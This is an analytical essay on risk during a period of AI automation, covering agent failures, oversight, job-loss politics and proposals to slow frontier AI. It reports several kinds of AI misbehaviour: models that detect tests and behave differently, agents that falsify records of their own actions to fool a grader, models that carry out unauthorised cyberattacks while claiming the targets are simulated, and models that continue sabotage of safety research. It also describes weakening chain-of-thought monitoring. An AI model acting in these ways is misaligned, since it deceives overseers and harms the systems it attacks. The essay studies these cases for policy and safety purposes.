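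These results are partly encouraging, because people can find and correct such failures with little effort. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3%, well above that of the single agent. But this requires someone to be in charge of the whole system. A hospital can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but nobody is in charge when the agents of a hospital, an insurer and 10,000 patients deal with one another.

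To be useful, agents also need access to a firm's systems. A bookkeeping agent has to see the accounts, and one that pays suppliers has to move money. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its work. The models in the July incidents had to find a way into other people's systems, but in an automated economy, firms would already have given agents the login details.

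Firms could then find it hard to stop using AI that turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI and UK AISI could pause their tests because few outsiders depended on them. But suppose the insurance firm whose agents settle nine claims in ten has kept only enough staff for the rest. Each day with the agents switched off would add a backlog that takes those staff nine days to clear. A government might hesitate to order a shutdown, even with good evidence of a fault, if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model. Firms could keep trained staff and a second supplier in reserve, but this costs money, and their competitors may not do the same.

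People also misuse AI deliberately. In November, British organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers can't recall a model once people have copied it.

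Victims can recover from most cyberattacks, so safeguards against AI helping people make biological weapons matter much more to this condition. A low average rate of misuse is not very reassuring for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could cause irreversible harm.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release largely by testing it, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In 96% of cases in UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A METR study of 19 alignment tests and 36 tests of ability, published in November, found that recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

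A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently because of it, but if it does, a good result may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being watched. A model that has seen thousands of fake companies in tests may also treat a real one as fake. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. Models' beliefs about whether they are being tested also complicate Anthropic's later results. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs of one simulated hacking exercise, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

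Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It has since added one. Adding tests after a failure is a good way to learn from mistakes, but it protects best against incidents similar to those that have already happened.

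If tests can't predict a model's behaviour, companies have to watch what it does in use. They usually have another AI read the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

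Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its summer incidents. But a monitor that read Mythos 5's chain of thought afterwards missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack also found ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small trials of such falsification. It was aimed at the automatic marker rather than at people, but people would have relied on the same records.

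### Could such systems do the safety research?

AI might still make the transitional stage safer if it could work out how to align more capable AI. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets the goal of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

He reasons that such an AI should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the AI researcher first and then finish the alignment work much faster with its help. They might be able to build the AI researcher even if they could never align a superintelligence alone.

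Sceptics reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to rebel. It would do the equivalent of years of research into the motives of AI systems, so it would surely discover any conflict between its own aims and its developers'. It would also know a great deal about computers, security and the people supervising it. Sceptics doubt, too, that companies racing one another would stay in Carlsmith's "sweet spot" long enough to benefit from it.

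Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. If he is right, AI will be able to do this research by the time it can rebel, though perhaps not much sooner. But an AI that could rebel might not want to. Developers would need it to pursue their aims reliably while it did the research, which could be far easier than giving a superintelligence values that people could trust forever.

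Much useful alignment work requires less ability than solving the whole problem. AI can look for flaws in training tasks, read millions of records for signs of cheating and run experiments that people have designed. Companies could even get some of this work from a misaligned model if they restricted what it could do and checked the results. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether alignment mostly takes a huge amount of ordinary research or requires a few breakthroughs that only a dangerously capable AI could make.

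It also depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a good example. The researchers suspected that cheating during training makes models more dangerous, so they trained one on 80 tasks vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy the program grading it. The model behaved much better before this training. An AI could have proposed and run this experiment, and people could have repeated it to check the result.

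Other questions are more conceptual, such as whether an AI that behaves well while people can stop it will behave equally well when they can't. Nobody can safely test this, so people have to judge the arguments, and human experts already disagree about which alignment research is any good. Carlsmith hopes that AI can first do a lot of experimental work on detecting deception and checking difficult research, which would make it safer to automate the conceptual work.

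Sabotage is not the only way he thinks the plan could fail:

- The AI might produce work that pleases its reviewers without being correct.
- There might be too few examples of good alignment research to train it on.
- The company might give the work too little time, money or compute.

Carlsmith considers the practical problems extremely serious and says he has no fancy answer to them. Research that makes AI more capable is often easier to check than safety research, because researchers can see whether a score goes up. AI could therefore speed up the creation of dangerous systems before it helps much in making them safe.

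The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early trial of AI as a safety researcher. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They couldn't have finished in time without it. But the AI made errors that they took some time to catch, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

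UK AISI has tested more directly whether models would undermine safety work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In a later round, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with such research, whereas earlier models often had. When the sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. The Opus 4.7 result is reassuring if the model believed the situation was real, but UK AISI warns that models' growing awareness of tests makes the results hard to interpret.

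Checking becomes harder as the volume of research grows. Suppose AI produces 1,000 pieces of safety research a month, and ten contain a serious hidden error. If people have time to check 100 pieces and catch four fifths of the errors in those, they will find fewer than one of the ten on average. If 7% of the research were faulty, they would find five or six cases and know that something was wrong. Human checks are therefore better at exposing a model that sabotages its work often than one that does so rarely. Inc. Russia reports that UK AISI warned the prime minister in a letter on 30 November that companies whose AI produces more than people can check will have to hand oversight to other AI systems, and that errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

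Carlsmith's side would gain support if independent researchers repeated AI's safety research and found that nearly all the results were correct. It would also gain support if methods that AI developed on one generation of models kept working on the next, including in situations that nobody had planned for. The sceptics would gain support if models became able to do original safety research only when they could also defeat the controls around them, or if a safety method worked until a model became capable enough to see through it.

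As a simpler first experiment, companies could hide serious errors and sabotage in a large body of AI-written research, then measure how many of these flaws their human and AI reviewers find. If the reviewers missed most of them, a company would have little reason to trust research by a more capable AI that might be hiding errors.

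## Would job losses create pressure to slow AI down?

If people can't rely on AI to make its successors safe, they may have to delay those successors until safety research catches up. A delay would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money, so governments are unlikely to impose one without strong public support. Job losses might create that support. Voters who ignore warnings about superintelligence would notice if AI put their neighbours out of work, and their anger could lead governments to restrain AI while people still control it.

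### Accidents and layoffs as warnings

In an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a ban on research that makes AI more capable as one of four ways humanity might survive. They argue that most people won't support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm, which an accident could show them. Preventing small accidents might therefore leave the public complacent and make a catastrophe more likely. They recommend "accident leveraging", in which people who worry about AI respond to an accident by working very hard to get a ban.

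In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) agree that a ban may be necessary but think accidents are an unreliable way to get one. If AI killed a few people, its developers could blame a technical fault and promise to fix it. A far worse accident might leave nobody able to respond. There might also be no accident, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was strong enough to take over.

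Mass layoffs are harder to dismiss as a fault. Sterri and Skjelbred would use the anger they cause to win an international ban on frontier research, meaning research on the most capable AI. Unions would lead the campaign, perhaps joined by small businesses that AI threatened to ruin. The argument has four premises:

- AI puts many people out of work before it can threaten humanity's survival.
- This happens quickly enough for workers to see it as a crisis they share.
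- Workers in many countries organise, and demand limits on research as well as help for themselves.
- Governments agree to a ban and keep enforcing it.

Speed matters because people tolerate job losses more easily when they happen slowly. New jobs appear, governments buy off discontent a little at a time, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude from this that, for now, people who want a ban might do better to support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a basic income, because those measures would make job losses easier to bear.

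Relying on job losses to create pressure to slow AI conflicts with the optimistic case for the automation stage, which requires displaced people to keep an income. If governments support these workers well, for example through wage insurance, they may reduce the public anger that could have prevented something worse than job losses.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious. They defend it by pointing out that societies generally let firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. But that is a poor defence of speeding up automation in the hope that workers will suffer, while opposing the payments that would help them.

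Sterri and Skjelbred also accept that mass unemployment could be dangerous in itself. It might give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power or raise the risk of war. Workers would also be unlikely to trust a movement that had helped to automate their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some safety advocates speed up automation while others build alliances with unions. They aren't sure this could work if the public found out, which is a serious problem because they have already published the plan in a journal.

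### Precedents and rivals

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they proposed only making good use of accidents that happen, not causing them. They also doubt that labour unrest leads to lasting bans. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought against new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop it, and other protests have mostly caused temporary delays. The best counterexample they offer is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired partly by worries about automation. But New Jersey gives up very little by keeping that law, while a country that gave up frontier AI might fall far behind its rivals in wealth and military power.

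Rivalry might also keep a national ban from achieving much. If protests led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could continue, and their faster growth would tempt other countries to keep developing AI too. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to coordinate across borders, but American workers have almost no influence over Chinese AI policy.

Job losses could still weaken political support for racing ahead on AI. Leicht observes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that President Trump's coalition includes both technology executives who want rapid progress and economic populists who promised voters jobs. They agree about AI as long as its effects on employment are hard to see. Large losses could split them, because politicians don't want to be blamed for unemployment. That might change American policy, even if China's stayed the same.

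Cappelen and colleagues' last objection is that AI becomes harder to get rid of as firms depend on it more. Fast automation could therefore make people want a ban while making that ban more disruptive. The objection is strong against a ban on AI that firms already use, but weaker against a ban on more capable systems. Under that ban, an insurance firm, for example, could keep the agents that settle its claims.

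### Would the warning come in time?

AI could become dangerous before firms had adopted enough of it to cause a backlash. Karnofsky similarly argues that AI scientists may arrive before lasting mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying for AI unless it makes money. They argue that companies therefore have to sell products while they develop AI, so rapid automation would probably come before AI that threatens humanity.

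AI companies can get the customers they need without mass layoffs. They can earn a lot from programmers and lawyers who use AI and keep their jobs, and investors also fund them because they expect profits years later. In 2026, AI companies could afford to speed up their research while American unemployment was falling.

Displacement may also be too gradual to unite workers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI to take over tasks bit by bit, so jobs would shrink before they disappear. It proposes a dedicated line in the European Union's 2028–2034 budget to protect displaced workers and retrain people continuously. If Sterri and Skjelbred are right about what makes workers organise, this support would make a ban less likely even as it helped European workers.

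But people can get angry before they lose their jobs, and Sterri and Skjelbred count well-founded expectations of automation as part of the warning. Young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, that they were afraid for careers they had just begun. Some feared going into debt to learn a skill that AI would make worthless (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht argues that even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if agents replaced junior office workers. According to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the real backlash hasn't started yet.

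Political pressure could therefore come years before lasting unemployment, which weakens the timing objection. Whether that pressure would slow AI down depends more on what angry people would ask for than on when the job losses come.

### What American voters opposed in 2026

The congressional elections of November 2026 gave some evidence. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them.

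The polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters, mainly because pollsters asked different questions. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). When the polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, with 1%. But in NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

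Voters can call any number of issues major but can name only one as the most important. NBC's figures therefore probably overstate how many votes data centres changed, while Cygnal's 1% doesn't show how many people dislike the AI industry. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Most voters also think AI does more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*.

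Relatively few of them seem to have been thinking about jobs. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and found that 65% opposed having one built in their community. Respondents explained their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the main reasons:

| Reason for opposing a local data centre | Share of respondents |
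|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. Some of the 13% who distrust AI may well have that fear, but most of the answers are about water, noise and money. Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy depends on people wanting to limit AI research to protect jobs, and none of these figures measures how many do.

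The elections do show that politicians respond when enough voters object. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said the state would be the centre of AI development. He later announced Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Opposition also crosses party lines. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon are on the same side of the issue.

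The campaigns had much less to offer on jobs. Mamo admitted he didn't think there was a robust set of policies yet. He suggested training and perhaps rules on layoffs caused by AI, but said it would be hard to prove that AI was the cause.

### Slowing deployment without slowing research

Unions' specific demands are mostly about where employers may use AI. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, supported a Colorado bill that would let voters decide whether heavy driverless trucks must carry a human operator. Alaska's House of Representatives has advanced a similar requirement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future*, an opinion article that opposes both measures. Such a law would protect drivers, but AI companies could keep training new models as fast as before.

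Limits on deployment could even shorten the automation stage, because they delay its beginning without delaying its end. Suppose again that superintelligence is six years away and firms would automate most office work in two. The table shows what happens if a law delays either deployment or research by three years:

| What the law delays | Most office work automated | Superintelligence | Time between them |
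|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Deployment | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Research | Year 2 | Year 9 | 7 years |
| Both | Year 5 | Year 9 | 4 years |

Delaying deployment would still spare workers a sudden upheaval and give governments more time to prepare for job losses. But people would have three fewer years of experience with widespread AI when superintelligence arrived.

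The example assumes the two are separate, but AI companies pay for research partly by selling AI. Lower sales would leave them with less money for data centres and might put off investors. In this example, though, the lost sales would have to delay superintelligence by three years just to restore the original four-year gap. Companies can also respond by using their best models internally, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

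Sterri and Skjelbred make a related argument against relying on a deployment ban. Investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to end or campaigned against it. The temptation to use the new systems would grow as the systems improved. Once a government gave in, firms would suddenly start using very capable AI, with little experience of weaker versions, and many more people would lose their jobs at the same time.

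### A bill that links jobs to compute

One American proposal does connect job protection with the pace of AI development. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required the government to approve AI products before their release, prevented AI from displacing workers, and gave the public a share of the industry's wealth.

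To deal with foreign rivals, the bill would also forbid the export of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. This would put pressure on countries that depend on American chips, but less on China, which also makes its own.

Its sponsors call it a pause in AI development, though existing data centres could keep running. Research would slow less if extra AI labour could make up for a shortage of compute, but researchers still dispute how far it can. Companies could also shift compute from their customers to their researchers, so a shortage might slow deployment before it slows research.

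The condition about jobs is ambiguous too. If it means that AI must never displace any workers, Congress could hardly satisfy it, and the moratorium might never end. If a retraining programme is enough, Congress could lift the moratorium without making AI research any safer.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors, and Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* considered it unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. But it shows that a labour politician can target compute, which is a much more useful target for slowing research than driverless vehicles.

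The September bill to ban superintelligence, the more direct attempt to limit capability, owes more to accidents than to job losses. Sanders mentioned the Hugging Face attack when he announced it, and Common Dreams describes the bill as a response to security failures at AI companies. Responding to accidents in this way is roughly what Cappelen and colleagues recommend, and the bill came when few Americans had lost their jobs to AI. But neither accidents nor job losses have yet produced a ban, and voters who already distrusted AI because of concerns about their jobs may have been more receptive to warnings about accidents.

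### Are workers good allies for safety advocates?

Leicht thinks worries about jobs could crowd out worries about catastrophe. People notice when their friends and relatives lose jobs, and they often vote on the issue. Politicians are also used to promising to protect jobs, and they can reuse old policies such as job guarantees or limits on automating particular tasks. A minister who answers questions about layoffs every day may have no time to deal with AI that deceives its testers.

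In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that safety advocates gain little from joining a broad coalition against AI. A union has no particular reason to support testing of frontier models when it could get a bill that deals only with jobs. If safety advocates add a clause on frontier AI to that bill, their allies may drop the clause as soon as industry lobbyists object. Leicht prefers a deal with the technology industry in which Congress would pass strong safety rules for frontier AI and, in return, override some state AI laws (*preemption*).

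In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim calls this a terrible idea. He agrees that other issues will probably get more attention than frontier safety, but concludes that safety advocates will need allies even more as a result. He argues that if they abandon unions and child-safety groups now, nobody will help them in the next policy dispute. He also doubts that such a deal could get the 60 votes it would probably need in the Senate. He prefers a narrower trade, in which federal rules on frontier safety would override only state laws on that subject.

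Broad coalitions have been good at blocking laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports. Leicht reasonably argues that opposing the ban was easy because it threatened every group's favourite policy, and that agreeing on a new law is much harder.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, is a better test because a labour union supported it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says the first letter from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, gave the impression that members would back almost any law against AI because they feared for their voices and their jobs. A later open letter showed more specific interest in the risk of human extinction. Workers who first oppose AI to protect their jobs can evidently come to care about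 extinction too. But the governor vetoed the bill.

By mid-2026, Congress was considering something close to Leicht's deal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. He attributes the change of mood in Washington to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. This supports Leicht's view that anger about jobs doesn't by itself lead to frontier safety rules, but counts against his claim that warning signs from AI itself wouldn't be enough either.

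The act also shows how the interests of workers and safety advocates can conflict. At an April event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026), policy analysts warned that a national standard could weaken workers' existing protections under state law. Hashim's narrower trade would avoid most of that conflict because states could still regulate how employers use AI, but it would also give the industry less reason to accept strict rules on its research.

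## Could companies and governments lengthen the stage on purpose?

The most prominent call to slow AI research in 2026 came in September from Amodei, who heads a leading AI company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. If they did, and kept selling the models they already have, the automation stage would last longer.

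### Amodei's plan

Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's later findings at Anthropic also suggest this. Second, the Hugging Face attack convinced him that more capable agents with the same flaws could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

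Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards in the test. That is a fair criticism of the dates, but a weaker answer to the general worry, since newer models are much better at breaking into networks.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough that researchers can learn from how they go wrong. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example of a three-year stage, the extra time would double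 or triple the usable time.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need help from governments, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to slow down together.
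3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Amodei suggests four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

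In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He doesn't propose to halt training or technical progress now, or to give up America's lead over China.

### The replies

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within a day and promised evaluators the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to AI newsletter writer Alberto. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI had already slowed down for a while after its own security incidents and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. But none of the endorsements included a number, so nobody committed to a particular speed.

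Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought Amodei's plan was far too weak and called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier development.

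President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and said whoever wins AI wins. In Alberto's account, Xi Jinping dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's development and shut it out of global AI governance. The Global Times had some grounds for this, because Amodei also wants tight controls on chip exports to China.

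### What has happened since September

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and doesn't establish a common auditor or a standard way of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The four layers don't slow progress, though they might make models safer.

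The United States and China have also moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be a useful start on Amodei's third step, though far short of an agreement about the speed of AI development.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start to train it, when they start to use it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Officials could block the training or use of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities. Finally, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

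The waiting period suits the automation stage well because it restricts only the developer's own use of a model. An insurance firm could start using a new model on the day of its release, while the developer's researchers would have to keep using the old one.

The better the new model is at research, the more time this gains. During a wait of w days, research continues at the old speed. If the new model would have made research s times as fast, the wait delays the company's progress by w × (1 − 1/s) days.

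| How much the new model speeds up research | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| Twice | 7 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days |

A waiting period delays a company most when each new model is a big leap over the last, which is also when people most need time to study the new model. Even then, the delay is always shorter than the waiting period itself.

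Anthropic has begun with waits of 14 days, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly little. He had compared Amodei's original plan to driving at 50 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous AI, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days.

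Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more welcoming but estimates an even smaller effect. In his group's model, 14-day waits delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the ability to automate nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. His proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, which it would have to do to gain that much time.

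Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Moving staff to safety work may be more valuable. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company will postpone the training again if its safeguards aren't good enough in January.

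A law is more likely than it was in September, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### Speeding up what helps

Amodei would slow the approach to superintelligence. Forethought suggests developing helpful tools sooner, such as automated forecasting and negotiation, so that they arrive before it. Funders and engineers can do this by investing in some technologies ahead of others and by encouraging or discouraging adoption.

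Forethought thinks this is worth trying as long as a sudden leap to superintelligence is fairly likely but not certain. It adds that people today have an advantage in working on early changes, because only they can do so and they can predict them better. Later, many more people will be paying attention to AI, and AI may do much of the work.

This route involves no bans, so nobody has to check compliance and every product on sale today would stay legal. A foundation could start tomorrow without approval from Congress or China. It adds usable time mostly by making the response faster, with little effect on the length of the stage.

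The weakness of this approach is that the helpful tools usually run on the same general models as other AI products. A negotiation assistant gets better when Anthropic or OpenAI trains a stronger model, and its subscription fees help pay for the next one. Funders can reduce this problem by paying for what the big developers neglect, such as reliable data, tests of whether a forecasting tool can be trusted, and staff who help a ministry use it. That work adds little to AI's general ability. But it can't delay superintelligence if a company is about to build it, so it can only supplement a slowdown.

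### Tools without autonomous general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposes a different limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems that have one or two of these properties, but not all three at a high level.

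Aguirre argues that tools like AlphaFold, self-driving cars and the chatbots of 2023 could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines, while people stayed in charge. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it does only that and pursues no plans of its own. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. The chatbots of 2023 were general and fairly intelligent, but needed a person to tell them what to do next.

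Governments would enforce this mainly by regulating compute. Companies would have to report using large amounts of it, and Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 calculations for training a model and 10^20 calculations per second for running one. Security features in the chips could stop big clusters from operating without permission. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of narrow or passive tools would face much lighter rules.

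Aguirre's rule would restrict today's automation products more than Amodei's plan would. Translation software and medical image readers would still be allowed. But the agents that now complete two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are general, quite intelligent and able to work alone for hours, which is why firms want them. An insurance clerk could keep using an AI that drafts letters on request, but the firm probably couldn't hand nine in ten claims to an agent. The stage would last longer, but it would include much less automation, and workers would be displaced more slowly.

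Programmers can also easily turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that feeds a chatbot's answer back to it as the next instruction. Aguirre's best answer is that a good agent takes more than a loop. Developers train good agents on long tasks, and inspectors could look for that training. A firm that turned a chatbot into an agent would also become liable for what the agent did.

A harder problem is that tools also speed up AI research. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while AI was still mainly assisting people. A ban on autonomy would have left most of that acceleration untouched, so much of the slowing would have to come from the limit on compute. Unless governments keep lowering that limit, it will become less effective as better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute.

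### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the final stage, superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

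The pause addresses the problem of response time. The bill would make American developers wait until inspectors were ready, whereas under most proposals AI keeps improving while officials draft rules and hire inspectors. Government delays would therefore lengthen the stage rather than use up the time it provides.

The bill also covers "precursor" traits, abilities that make a system dangerous before it is superintelligent. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the ability to subvert shutdown commands as an example. Casar adds the abilities to develop biochemical weapons and to replace humans in developing new AI, in a statement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

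The department would monitor frontier systems from training to retirement, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and, if necessary, oversee the destruction of a superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face permanent dissolution, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

Whether the law would cover the agents that firms use now depends on how officials read it. The summary by Sanders and Casar sets a low threshold and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach it, so the best general agents of late 2026 might already count. Several also have a worrying record on precursors, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic carried out unauthorised cyberattacks during the summer. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Under a milder reading, a developer could train the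 dangerous behaviour out and keep selling the product, because the department's task is to supervise the removal of such abilities. AI that routes lorries or reads invoices would remain legal under either reading.

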